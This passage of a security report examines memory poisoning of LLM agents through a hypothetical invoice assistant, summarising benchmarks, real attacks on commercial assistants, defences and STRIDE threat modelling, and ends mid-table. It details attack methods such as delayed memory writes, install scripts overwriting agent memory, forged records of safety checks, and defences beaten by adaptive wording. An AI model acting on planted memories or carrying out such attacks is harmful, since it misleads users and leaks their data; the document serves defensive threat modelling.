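Emails that simply asked the agent to save something without telling the user never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. A team that tests its application only with such crude commands could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. MiniMax-M2.5 usually exposed the attack when a user was present, but only because it tended to reveal its reasoning in its replies. Zhang and colleagues warn that these writes may be harder to notice with models that show less of what they are doing.

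The use rates are far above the 17.40% that Dash and colleagues measured on OpenClaw, possibly for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues kept only cases in which directly inserting a false memory had already changed GPT-5.4's behaviour in OpenClaw. This selection, which left 108 of 200 candidates, favours a high use rate. MEMGHOST also learned to target the files that OpenClaw loads in every session rather than the notes it has to search for, so where an entry is stored can matter as much as whether it is stored.

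Existing defences missed many of the emails. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 91.59% of them. AgentDoG, which reviews the agent's whole record of actions, missed 93.46% on OpenClaw and 40.38% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside data still stored the false memory in 49.07% of cases.

Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done was more effective at exposing the attack. When GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw was asked for this report, only 7.1% of its replies gave no sign of the attack. The agent still wrote the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the report and delete the entry. During a scheduled run, no user is present to ask for the report.

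### Demonstrations on deployed products

Security researchers had shown that memory poisoning worked on commercial products before these benchmarks existed. Dash and colleagues cite an attack on Google's Gemini that Johann Rehberger published in February 2025 in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. The attack delays the memory write until later in the conversation, and the conditional commands in MPBench use the same principle.

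In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which demonstrated an attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents with memory. According to Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, a malicious web page caused the agent to store instructions that could influence later, unrelated conversations.

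Researchers at Cisco used a different method to attack Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A user asks the agent to set up a downloaded software project. The agent offers to install missing packages, and the user agrees. One package includes a script that runs during installation and overwrites the agent's memory files for every project. The script also changes a settings file so that the attacker's text enters the context before each request, and turns the memory feature back on if the user has disabled it.

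*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article by a Cisco researcher for the software security organisation OWASP, uses the name MemoryTrap for an attack on Claude Code's memory. In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt. The poisoned agent advised the user to put a secret access key directly into shared source code and gave no warning. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an interview published in April 2026, described the attack as recently disclosed and already fixed.

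The fix, in version 2.1.50, removed user memories from the system prompt. This gives poisoned entries less authority but does not prevent a script from writing them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including any script running under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. That position has some logic, since a script with the user's rights could steal files without touching the agent's memory. But a poisoned memory can keep causing the agent to give bad advice after the user has deleted the package.

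MemoryTrap used none of the four write channels, because the script changed the files without any decision by the model. Dash and colleagues deliberately exclude attackers who can change memory directly. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) point out in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* that programming agents offer a less technical way to modify memory directly. Many of these agents load a project's memory file at the start of each session, and anyone who can get a change to the shared project accepted can edit that file. A data flow diagram should therefore show everyone and everything that can write to the memory store, as well as the application's own memory writer. For the invoice assistant, this would include administrators, backup tools and any other program with access to the database.

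### Attempts seen in the wild

The Gemini and Bedrock cases were both demonstrations by researchers, although Dash and colleagues list them among "real-world incidents". In February, Microsoft (2026) reported attempts by businesses to influence real users. Its security team examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, intended to plant promotional content in an assistant's memory.

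The companies put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. With some prompts, the companies tried to store whole passages of advertising. The companies were legitimate businesses in fields such as finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Any website owner can generate these buttons with free tools, which their makers advertise as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

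Microsoft counted attempts rather than successful writes, so its figures don't show how often the attempts worked. It says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. It does not document a case where a planted memory led to a loss. The report is good evidence that outsiders want to write to the memory of other people's assistants and have easy ways to try.

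The method also falls outside the threat model behind MPBench, which assumes that the attacker cannot send messages as the user. A prefilled link makes this possible, because the assistant receives the company's text as the user's own request. If the invoice assistant accepted such links, a supplier could email one to the clerk. When the clerk clicked it, the application would record the clerk as the author of the supplier's words, unless it recorded that the text came from a link.

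## What a poisoned memory does in later sessions

A false note in the invoice assistant's long-term memory does harm only if the application retrieves it in a later session and the model then uses it. The attack's overall success rate is

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved).

Each factor has its own denominator. Dash and colleagues combined the last two, retrieval and use, into one rate, but measuring them separately shows which part of the application stopped an attack or let it through.

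### Six models, stage by stage

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues measured all three stages in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026). Their attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. They made 700 test cases by pairing false memories with documents from 15 sources, such as news articles, court filings and code. In 500 cases, the false memory had a behaviour goal: it was meant to change the assistant's answers, for example by inventing a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it had an action goal and was meant to change what an agent does with its tools.

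One language model proposed wordings for the attack and another criticised the failures, until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories. A write counted as a success only if the stored text kept the attacker's meaning. The tests covered six models and two memory designs. In one design, the model saves memories itself by calling a tool. In the other, a separate memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to keep, as the invoice assistant's memory writer does.

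| Model | Behaviour goals: model writes | Behaviour goals: manager writes | Action goals: model writes | Action goals: manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

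The attacker's claim was written to memory less often when there was a separate memory manager, probably because the claim has to appear in the conversation and the manager then has to select it.

These rates depend heavily on wording. In a smaller test where the model itself saved memories, GPT-5.4 stored 97.5% of false memories that came with an explicit request to save them, but only 8.3% of those phrased as a passing remark. The supplier's sentence about forwarding invoices is closer to a passing remark. But that test did not cover separate memory managers, and HERMES stored most of the plain false facts in MPBench.

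When an attack failed, the user usually learned nothing about it. In the cases with behaviour goals where the model saved nothing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused 41.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. GPT-5.5 generally answered the user's question without mentioning the attack, so a clerk using it would not know that a supplier's mailbox was sending attacks.

### Related and unrelated requests

Pulipaka and colleagues then tested 400 of the false memories in new sessions, without the original document. Half of the later requests were about the same subject as the memory. The ranges below cover the six models.

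| Goal and later request | Retrieval rate, given a write | Use rate, given retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Behaviour, unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Action, related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Action, unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

The abstract on the ICML website describes the 60–89% as a share of successful injections, but the full paper calls it a share of successful retrievals. The second description fits the experiment, because the researchers placed the memory in the context window before measuring its use.

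A poisoned memory related to the user's request is effective because it looks like useful background. The model can follow a false preference and still appear to do what the user asked. This is usually the situation for the invoice assistant, since almost everything the clerk asks for involves invoices.

The retrieval rates in the table come from a system in which a small language model selects the relevant memories. A similarity search that always returns a fixed number of entries is less selective. When it returned 15 entries from a store of 40 to 60, it included the poisoned behaviour memory for 34–44% of unrelated requests. Returning only five reduced this to 3–6%. This change did not help with action memories, which the search returned for about 99% of unrelated requests because they resembled agents' tasks in general.

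### Multiplying the stages

Multiplying the separately measured rates for GPT-5.5 with related behaviour goals gives 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50. Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same cases through all three stages and found a higher rate, 58.0%. The counts below, out of 100 related goals, are calculated from their percentages.

| Model and goal | Written | Then retrieved | Then used |
|---|---|---|---|
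| GPT-5.5, behaviour | 100 | 95 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5, action | 79 | 78 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, behaviour | 72 | 63 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, action | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two figures for GPT-5.5 differ because the separate rates come from different sets of cases. The write rate covers all 500 behaviour goals. The 54% use rate includes memories that the retrieval step would have left out, which the model may have been less likely to use. Other memories in the context window and chance may also have contributed to the difference. Multiplying separate rates therefore gives a rough estimate, and a team can get a more reliable figure by following the same cases from start to finish.

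The table also shows that a lower write rate may give little protection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 28 fewer behaviour memories than GPT-5.5 but acted on only 6 fewer, because it used a larger share of those it retrieved. Its advantage over GPT-5.5 was much larger on action goals. For unrelated requests, overall success was at most 1% on behaviour goals and 5% on action goals across the five models in this analysis.

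### The software around the model

A model's write rate in one application may not hold in another. Pulipaka and colleagues ran three models in imitations of three companies' assistants. Each setup had its own system prompt, memory tool, place for stored memories and way of presenting documents. The table gives write rates over the same 100 cases.

| Model | GPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
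|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 stored almost every false memory in one setup and almost none in the other two. Claude's resistance also depended partly on the setup. On action goals, its write rate was 6% in its own setup and 56% in the GPT-style one. Part of this gap may come from the attack's wording, which matched the name of the memory tool in the GPT-style setup. The experiment changed every part of the setup at once, so it does not show which part mattered.

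The researchers also took attacks that had worked in their test setups and tried them on the companies' live websites. The attacks succeeded in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, 22 of 25 on Kimi and 16 of 25 on Gemini. This suggests that the test setups were realistic, but it can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would work.

### Defences under adaptive attack

The same study tested three defences in the design where the model writes its own memories. The simplest was a system-prompt instruction not to save anything merely because a document contained a request to do so. In the second, another model repeatedly revised the system-prompt instructions based on where they had failed. The third, called spotlighting, put markers around the document and added a reminder not to trust it. An adaptive attacker who could see the defended prompt then searched for a new wording of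 the attack. Each cell below gives the write rate on behaviour goals for the original attack, then for the adaptive one.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions | 94.6% → 90.4% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 89.4% → 96.6% |
| Revised instructions | 1.2% → 15.2% | 0% → 0% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% |
| Spotlighting | 4.6% → 4.8% | 0% → 0% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% |
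| Simple instructions and spotlighting | 1.8% → 2.6% | 0% → 0% | 3.4% → 3.0% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

The figure for DeepSeek is 21.8% in the paper's text and 25.2% in its table, both far above the original 0.4%. Under the revised instructions, models still saved a memory in nearly every case when users asked directly.

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the original, so these figures are not upper limits. Spotlighting seems to protect Kimi in this table, with a write rate of 3.2%. In a further test, moving the attack from the end of the document to nearer the beginning raised Kimi's write rate to 61%. A defence may therefore look reliable only because the attack was poorly placed.

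A separate model that scanned documents for planted instructions caught at least 99.9% of them and raised no false alarms. The test used 20 fixed attack templates and no adaptive attacker.

### Five memory systems compared

MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows the poison for longer. Each of its 155 trajectories is a sequence of 3 to 60 task sessions that share one memory. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. In most tests, the agent reads the poison in the first session and then carries on with its tasks. The attacker's goals include sending an unwanted email and transferring a small sum of money.

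They distinguish two ways for poison to reach a later session:

- Persistence means that the application retrieves an entry from the original write.
- Propagation means that it retrieves a later entry that also carries the poison. For example, an agent that acts on a false preference may save a record of having done so.

Behavioural reach measures the harm. It is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal in at least one later session:

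behavioural reach = runs with at least one affected later session / all runs,

task-level reach = affected later sessions / all later sessions.

The table covers 93 trajectories using GPT-5.6 Luna, each of which stays within one kind of work. The retrieval rate is a share of all later sessions, including those in runs where the write failed. Each cell gives the result for ordinary poison, then for an optimised version.

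| Memory system | Main form of storage | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.92% → 97.85% | 89.84% → 93.37% | 21.02% → 44.01% | 45.70% → 70.97% |
| Graphiti | Graph of entities and relations | 98.39% → 100% | 33.43% → 30.61% | 7.76% → 9.31% | 24.73% → 30.11% |
| Letta | Core notes and a searchable archive | 98.92% → 95.70% | 64.88% → 72.21% | 15.30% → 46.26% | 16.67% → 50.54% |
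| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.75% → 77.42% | 56.70% → 71.65% | 7.90% → 21.02% | 14.52% → 39.78% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records | 97.85% → 98.92% | 86.18% → 92.81% | 20.38% → 29.76% | 38.71% → 66.67% |

Graphiti stored almost all of the poison, but the poison reached few tasks. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns only short statements about relations between entities. In one banking run, the record contained the poison word for word, but the search results left it out. In Memora, by contrast, retrieving a harmless fact can bring a poisoned record linked to it into the context window.

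A language model optimised the poison using a description of the memory system and feedback from separate practice tasks. The share of retrievals that led to the attacker's goal rose for all five systems, often with little change in storage or retrieval. In Letta, it rose from 23.59% to 64.06%. The poison also spread more. Entries written after the original attack appeared in about 23% of Letta's poisoned retrievals before optimisation and 54% afterwards, so deleting the original entry would often leave copies behind.

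A test that ends with the session where the agent reads the poison can miss most of the harm. With optimised poison, A-MEM's agent carried out the attacker's goal in that first session in 19.35% of runs, but did so in a later session in 70.97%. For Graphiti, the figures were 4.30% and 30.11%. The later figures are higher partly because each run had seven or eight later sessions on average, and the agent could fail in any of them.

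The choice of model also matters after retrieval. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Letta loaded the poisoned memory into every later session, yet the model carried out the attacker's goal in only 15.09% of tasks, compared with 46.26% for Luna.

### The effect of time and accumulated history

In the trajectories that mix all four kinds of work, task-level reach fell from 22.34% on tasks of the kind the poison targeted to 3.54% on other tasks for A-MEM, and from 10.94% to zero for Graphiti. Reach also declined as more sessions passed after the attack, except in Letta, where it stayed at around 15% after more than 30 sessions. Letta supplies its core notes in every session without searching for them, so newer entries don't make a poisoned core note less likely to appear.

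Yang and colleagues then filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the mixed trajectories began. Each cell gives the result without this history, then with it.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% → 37.98% | 8.24% → 4.66% | 46.77% → 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% → 5.32% | 2.73% → 1.54% | 25.00% → 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% → 7.94% | 14.29% → 0% | 37.90% → 0% |
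| Mem0 | 38.02% → 19.38% | 6.43% → 2.58% | 32.26% → 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42% → 44.18% | 8.44% → 5.32% | 60.48% → 45.16% |

The history weakened the attack in all five systems, although they still stored about as much poison as before. The attack's fall to zero in Letta may have the same cause as its earlier persistence there. Poison that reaches the core notes first tends to stay, and new poison seems to have difficulty getting in once harmless material fills them.

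Memora's result shows how a low rate per task adds up over a run. The attacker's goal appeared in only 5.32% of later tasks, but it appeared at least once in 45.16% of runs, which averaged about 21 later tasks each. The clerk might give the invoice assistant that many tasks in a day.

These results suggest that an assistant is most exposed soon after installation, when its memory is nearly empty. But the harmless history consisted of general conversations, including requests for film recommendations. A store full of real notes about invoices might crowd out a false one more effectively, or make it look more normal.

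### Records that are harmless alone

A check on each new entry can fail even if it judges every entry correctly. In July 2026, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) published a benchmark of 1,227 cases that tests this. It is called *MemPoison*, like the attack by Wang and colleagues, but is a separate work. The cases fall into three groups:

- A single record is harmful by itself, such as a false server address.
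- Several records look harmless separately but mislead the model when it reads them together.
- A dormant record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a month-end report.

A supplier could use the second method over several weeks. One email says that an outside auditor now checks the supplier's accounts, another that the auditor needs copies of invoices, and a third gives the auditor's address. A filter that reads one note at a time would not flag any of these as an attack.

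The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the attacker's intended answer, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Single record | Records in combination | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Language model as judge before storage | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Ranking by reliability of source at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
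| Several defences together | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check nearly eliminated attacks that used a single record but left more than a fifth of those that combined several. Ranking by source had almost no effect on single-record attacks, but it was the best individual defence against combined ones, probably because a combined attack fails if the search omits one of its records.

To confirm that the poison caused the wrong answers, Gao and colleagues removed records from the retrieved set and ran the model again. Let D(A) be the change in the answer when they remove record A, and D(A, B) the change when they remove both. They define the interaction between two records as

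Ω(A, B) = D(A) + D(B) − D(A, B).

Ω is positive when an attack needs both records, because removing either one stops it and removing the other has no further effect. When all the pieces of a combined attack passed the checks before storage and a search returned them together, they caused a wrong answer 83.6% of the time. The application has a second opportunity to check for combinations at retrieval, when it can examine the records as a group.

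### Forged records of past checks

A false memory can also be about the agent's own work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, FARMA, that plants records of safety checks the agent never made. With such a record in memory, an invoice assistant might skip the check on a supplier's new bank account because the check appears to have been done already.

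FARMA first adds three forged records in the style of the agent's own log, then ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The repetition makes the forged records more likely to be retrieved. It also defeats defences that look for entries unlike the rest, because the forgeries become the majority. The attacker needs write access to the memory, for instance through a compromised plugin, and can label the entries as the agent's own. The supplier lacks that access, but the false precedents in MPBench show that agents will also store similar claims from ordinary content.

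In tests of 50 trials each, FARMA made a medical-records agent skip validation in every trial with each of three models. It succeeded in 52% of trials with a question-answering agent and 48% with a shopping agent. Those two agents could see search results or product details that competed with the forged records, while the medical agent could rely only on its memory.

The researchers' own defence, SENTINEL, looks for suspicious phrases and implausible claims. It reduced these rates to between 0% and 6%, but they acknowledge that it gave little protection once an attacker reworded the forgeries. Rahman and Kim confirmed this in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) with forgeries in plain English, which succeeded against GPT-4o in about 98% of trials without a defence and 100% with SENTINEL. Signing each entry did not help either, because the compromised plugin was an authorised writer, so its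 signatures were valid.

Rahman and Kim instead keep a separate log, writable only by the code that runs the agent's actions. When the agent tries to skip a check, the application searches the log for a record of that check for the same subject. If it finds none, the agent has to carry out the check. In tests with three models, no forgery succeeded against this defence, and it never blocked a legitimate skip. Searching a log of 1,000 events took about 1.5 milliseconds.

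The method protects only the decisions that a developer connects to the log. It also does not detect when a check has become out of date. Unless the developer sets an expiry date, an assistant that confirmed a supplier's account in March could still skip the check in June, after the account number had changed. A simple false preference, such as one for forwarding invoices, may have no executed step to look up.

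### Memory design and time in the threat model

A data flow diagram of the invoice assistant should show memory as a loop. The prompt builder passes stored notes to the model, the model's output enters the transcript, and the memory writer turns the transcript into new notes. A poisoned note can spread to later notes through this loop, so to clean up after an attack, the team needs to know which notes were in the context window when the assistant wrote each later note.

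The description of the memory store should include how notes reach the context window. If the assistant loads every note in every session, one successful write exposes all later requests to the poison. If it searches for notes, the team should record how many notes the search returns, whether it can return none, and whether it also loads notes linked to a result. A change to any of these details, or to the model, is a reason to repeat the tests.

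The threat model should also state how long a poisoned memory affects the assistant. To measure this, the team can plant the supplier's sentence in two copies of the assistant, one with an empty memory and one with several months of real notes, and run a few weeks of typical requests through both. It should record how many requests are affected and for how long. The usual injection test wouldn't measure this because it lasts one session and would end before the assistant retrieved the note.

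## STRIDE applied element by element

STRIDE works from the diagram, so a team can use it before anyone writes code, whereas measuring the harm from a poisoned note requires an assistant to test. The invoice assistant's three data stores and four processes give 34 threats under the per-element table, not counting those for the clerk, the senders or the data flows. The 34 include repudiation for the transcript, because it also serves as a log of what the clerk asked and what the assistant did.

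### The invoice assistant

Each cell gives one threat, followed by a check in italics. Most cells could hold several threats, and those listed mostly involve text from outside the company.

| Data store | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | An intruder rewrites an earlier turn. *Sign each turn and verify it before use.* | A colleague deletes the turn that approved a payment. *Copy approvals to a log that nobody can edit.* | A clerk at another company receives the conversation. *Match company and user on every read.* | A huge email fills the context window. *Limit the length of each tool result.* |
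| Document index | An intruder changes the account number in a stored contract. *Compare passages with the original file.* | | The search returns a salary file. *Check the clerk's rights at insertion.* | One supplier's near-identical documents crowd out the rest. *Cap the passages from one source.* |
| Long-term memory | A compromised backup program rewrites a note. *Restrict writers and sign notes.* | | Someone with a stolen copy of the database reads the notes. *Encrypt them.* | Trivial notes push useful ones out of the search results. *Cap the notes from one source.* |

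| Process | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt builder | Another program poses as the prompt builder and instructs the model. *Give each component its own credentials.* | Control markers in an email end its message early. *Encode outside text as ordinary tokens.* | Nobody can show which notes reached the model. *Log the ID of every text inserted.* | A competitor's prices enter the window for a reply to a supplier. *Admit only what every recipient may read.* | Long passages leave no room for the clerk's question. *Reserve space for it.* | A supplier's words enter the developer message through a note. *Give each note the priority of its least trusted source.* |
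| Model | A false server poses as the model provider. *Verify the server's certificate.* | Text in an email changes the model's answer. *Train and test for resistance; no check is complete.* | No record shows what led to a tool request. *Keep the context window with each request.* | A reply to a supplier repeats confidential terms. *Scan outgoing drafts.* | An email sends the model into endless tool calls. *Cap the calls per request.* | A supplier's text makes the model request a tool. *Leave permission decisions to the tool runner.* |
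| Memory writer | Text in an email imitates a message from the clerk. *Take the author from the message record.* | An email gets a false forwarding preference stored. *Accept preferences only from the clerk's own messages.* | The note does not show that its claim came from a supplier. *Store the source with the note.* | A note preserves a password from an email. *Exclude secrets from notes.* | An email full of "facts" produces hundreds of notes. *Cap the notes per session.* | A coding fault runs email text as a command. *Run the writer with minimal rights.* |
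| Tool runner | A program poses as the tool runner to the mail server. *Use short-lived credentials.* | A crafted attachment name points outside its folder. *Validate every path.* | Nobody can show who requested an outgoing email. *Log the request and the approval.* | Invoices go to an outside address. *Allow only the customer's address on file.* | Mass mailings get the company's account blocked. *Limit the sending rate.* | A stored note directs the mail tool. *Ask the clerk to approve new recipients.* |

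Engineers have had good defences against many of these threats for decades, including credentials for each component and limits on sending. Tampering with the model is the clearest exception, because training and testing only reduce the failure rate.

### Where the forwarding attack appears

The supplier's false sentence about forwarding invoices falls under four STRIDE categories. It is tampering when the memory writer stores the sentence, and repudiation because the note has no record of its origin. In a later session, it becomes elevation of privilege when the note controls the mail tool, and information disclosure when the tool sends the invoices out. The tables do not connect these entries, so a reader could take them for four separate problems.

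Information disclosure fits best, because an outsider reads invoices without permission. The tool runner can apply a conventional check by comparing the recipient with the customer's address on file, regardless of why the model chose that recipient. This check is therefore sensible to build first, although it would not stop an answer based on a false note from misleading the clerk.

Elevation of privilege is a looser fit, because the supplier never gains an account or a permission. Microsoft's training page *Threat modeling framework* describes the category as "Having permissions I shouldn't have". *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), the Microsoft memo that set out STRIDE, describes it more broadly, including a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user, which is the confused deputy again. One fault the memo names is missing impersonation, where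 the server does not take on the client's rights while handling the request. Fixing that fault would not help the invoice assistant, because the request in the later session comes from the clerk, who is entitled to send invoices. An assistant limited to the clerk's rights could still forward them.

Hernan and colleagues define repudiation as taking an action and being able to plausibly deny it. The supplier may never have to deny anything, because nobody can connect the note with the email. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition, an illegal operation by an untrusted user whom nobody can trace, fits this case better. An ordinary log would still be little use, because it would correctly record that the memory writer added a note at five o'clock but wouldn't link the note to the email.

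The repudiation cell for long-term memory is empty because the notes are not a log, so a team that examined only the stores would not check where a note came from. The attack could also be classed as spoofing, since the 1999 memo lists the "Ability to change the identity associated with an object" as a sign of that category. The supplier wrote the sentence, but the note presents it as the clerk's wish. However, the per-element table considers spoofing only for external entities and processes, so it also has no spoofing cell for a note with a false author.

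### Whether a permitted write is tampering

Tampering is the hardest category to judge, because the memory writer has permission to add the harmful note. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) studies attacks in which one or a few turns of ordinary interaction lead an agent to store harmful instructions or preferences, without the attacker breaching a privilege boundary.

Microsoft's definitions of tampering differ in whether they cover such a write. The training page defines it as "Changing data without authorization", and Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) as "The unauthorized ability to change something". An analyst who checked authorisation by reading the database's access list would find nothing wrong, since the memory writer is on it. Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* refers to malicious modification, which covers the supplier's intent, but its examples begin with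 unauthorised changes to stored data. Shostack's chart requires only that someone modifies data or code. That wording covers the false note, but also every genuine preference the clerk asks the assistant to save.

The 1999 memo is the most useful here because its features of tampering include "Causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly", which describes the supplier's email almost exactly. Hernan and colleagues reach a similar result by starting from integrity, the property that tampering violates. They define it as data changing only in appropriate ways and through appropriate people, and a supplier is not an appropriate person to set the clerk's preferences. In their sales example, they also count adding a false entry to a list as tampering, so the supplier's email still qualifies even though it adds a note and leaves the existing ones alone.

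Tampering therefore fits on the broader definitions, but the usual remedies don't work here. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Tampering (STRIDE)* recommends cryptography such as digital signatures and HMACs, a common type of message authentication code. The memory writer holds the key, so the false note would pass verification, just as the supplier's email does in a signed transcript. An analyst who listed tampering as the threat to long-term memory and signatures as the remedy would have identified the right threat without mitigating it.

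For this threat, the analyst should at least write down who causes the change and through which program, because the category name alone suggests access control. Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to get too hung up on terminology, which is good advice for most other threats.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues saw a related problem when they applied a STRIDE-based method for AI services to their email-processing system. The method's list of threats did not include data poisoning, so they had to classify it under older categories such as tampering. The method also missed prompt injection.

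### What an ordinary diagram leaves out

The tables above depend on a diagram that shows the prompt builder and the memory writer as separate processes, which an ordinary diagram might not do. To keep the diagram readable, Hernan and colleagues suggest collapsing similar elements inside one trust boundary into a single element, and in their own example they merge the collection and analysis processes.

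If the invoice assistant's team applied the same rule, the prompt builder, memory writer and tool runner would become one process called "the application", and their 18 cells would be reduced to 6. "Tampering with the application" suggests an intruder who changes its code. Long-term memory would become a database that the application writes and reads for itself, and few reviewers would examine it. The rule is safe for programs that handle the same data for the same purpose. The memory writer decides what is stored and the prompt builder decides what the model reads, so they should remain separate processes even if they share a server and a programming language.

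The symbol for a data store also doesn't show where its contents came from. A note from the clerk and a note from a supplier's email both go inside the same pair of parallel lines. *MemLineage* (2026) describes two kinds of write to an agent's memory: the application saves some entries at the user's request, and the agent saves others when it judges an observation worth keeping. A diagram with one arrow into memory doesn't show even this simple distinction.

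A team can show the difference with ordinary symbols by drawing two stores, one for notes taken from the clerk's own messages and one for everything else. The stores have to be separated by origin. *From Storage to Steering* describes a segregated design that separates memory by subject, keeping user preferences and history apart from system policies, so the supplier's false preference would be stored with the genuine ones.

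The remaining gap is in the questions the analyst asks. Analysts usually ask who can write to a data store, and "only the memory writer" sounds reassuring. The team should also ask whose text can influence what the memory writer stores. For the invoice assistant, that includes the clerk, every sender whose email the tool runner fetches, and the author of any passage the model repeats. This question needs no new category, and it led to the memory writer's tampering entry in the table.

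### STRIDE with conversational threats

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE-per-element to their healthcare assistant and combined it with a list of known attacks, which they divided into three types. Conventional threats include eavesdropping and stolen passwords. Adversarial threats target machine-learning models, for example by extracting a copy of one. Conversational threats work through the text a language model receives, and include direct and indirect prompt injection. The list came mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, with additions from OWASP and ordinary security practice.

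They used STRIDE to decide where to look and the list to identify what they might find. This division is sensible, since the word "tampering" alone would not lead an analyst to think of instructions hidden in a knowledge base. For reasons of space, they published the analysis of only four elements: the user, the data flow from the user to the web application, the Data Pipeline store and the model.

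They drew the language model as a process rather than a data store because they wanted entries for spoofing and elevation of privilege, which a data store would not have. They ran the model on their own infrastructure, but they say that if they had called a provider's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats.

That convention would be a mistake for the invoice assistant. Nagaraja and Bahsi classify indirect prompt injection as tampering with the model, but the per-element table does not apply tampering to external entities. A team that rented its model and followed the convention would have no entry for indirect injection, although the attack works the same way wherever the model runs. The diagram should show the model as a process whether or not the team rents it.

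Direct prompt injection appears twice in their results, once at the flow from the user and once at the model. They consider the repetition useful because different people can act on each entry. Security engineers can filter the input, while data scientists can train the model to reject it.

Memory poisoning fits their types less well. They classify changes to stored data as a conventional threat caused by weak access control, and indirect injection as a conversational threat to the model. In the invoice assistant, conversational text changes the stored data, which neither entry describes. They also assume that the model's outputs are trustworthy and leave over-reliance on them out of scope. The invoice assistant's memory writer reads the model's answers, so making the same assumption here would leave out one of the routes by which a supplier's claim can reach memory.

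### Severity scores

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, then applied STRIDE to four example systems: a chatbot under development, a chatbot on the user's own device, a cloud application and an agent that assists a user. They reworded the categories for language models, so that tampering, for instance, covers training data, retrieved data, the model's inputs and outputs, and the environment the model runs in.

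They scored each threat with version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on the design as well as the attack. Impersonating the user scores 6.4 in the cloud application, which an attacker can reach from anywhere, and 5.0 on the user's device, where the attacker needs physical access or malware.

The agent is the example closest to the invoice assistant. A malicious email with a hidden instruction scores 7.1 and counts as tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The agent has a memory of past context, but no entry covers poisoning it. The nearest entry is the manipulation of stored data for retrieval. Moia and colleagues attribute this to an insider or to someone who has stolen credentials or bypassed the security mechanisms, but the supplier can poison the memory without being either.

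CVSS is hard to apply to memory. The base score uses eight parameters, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much confidentiality the victim loses. If the damage stays within the attacked component, the score is the sum of a figure for ease of attack and one for impact, rounded up to one decimal place. The supplier's attack, for example, might arrive by email, be complex, need no account, depend on the clerk asking for the mail and slightly damage integrity.

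| Outcome | Loss of confidentiality | Ease of attack | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
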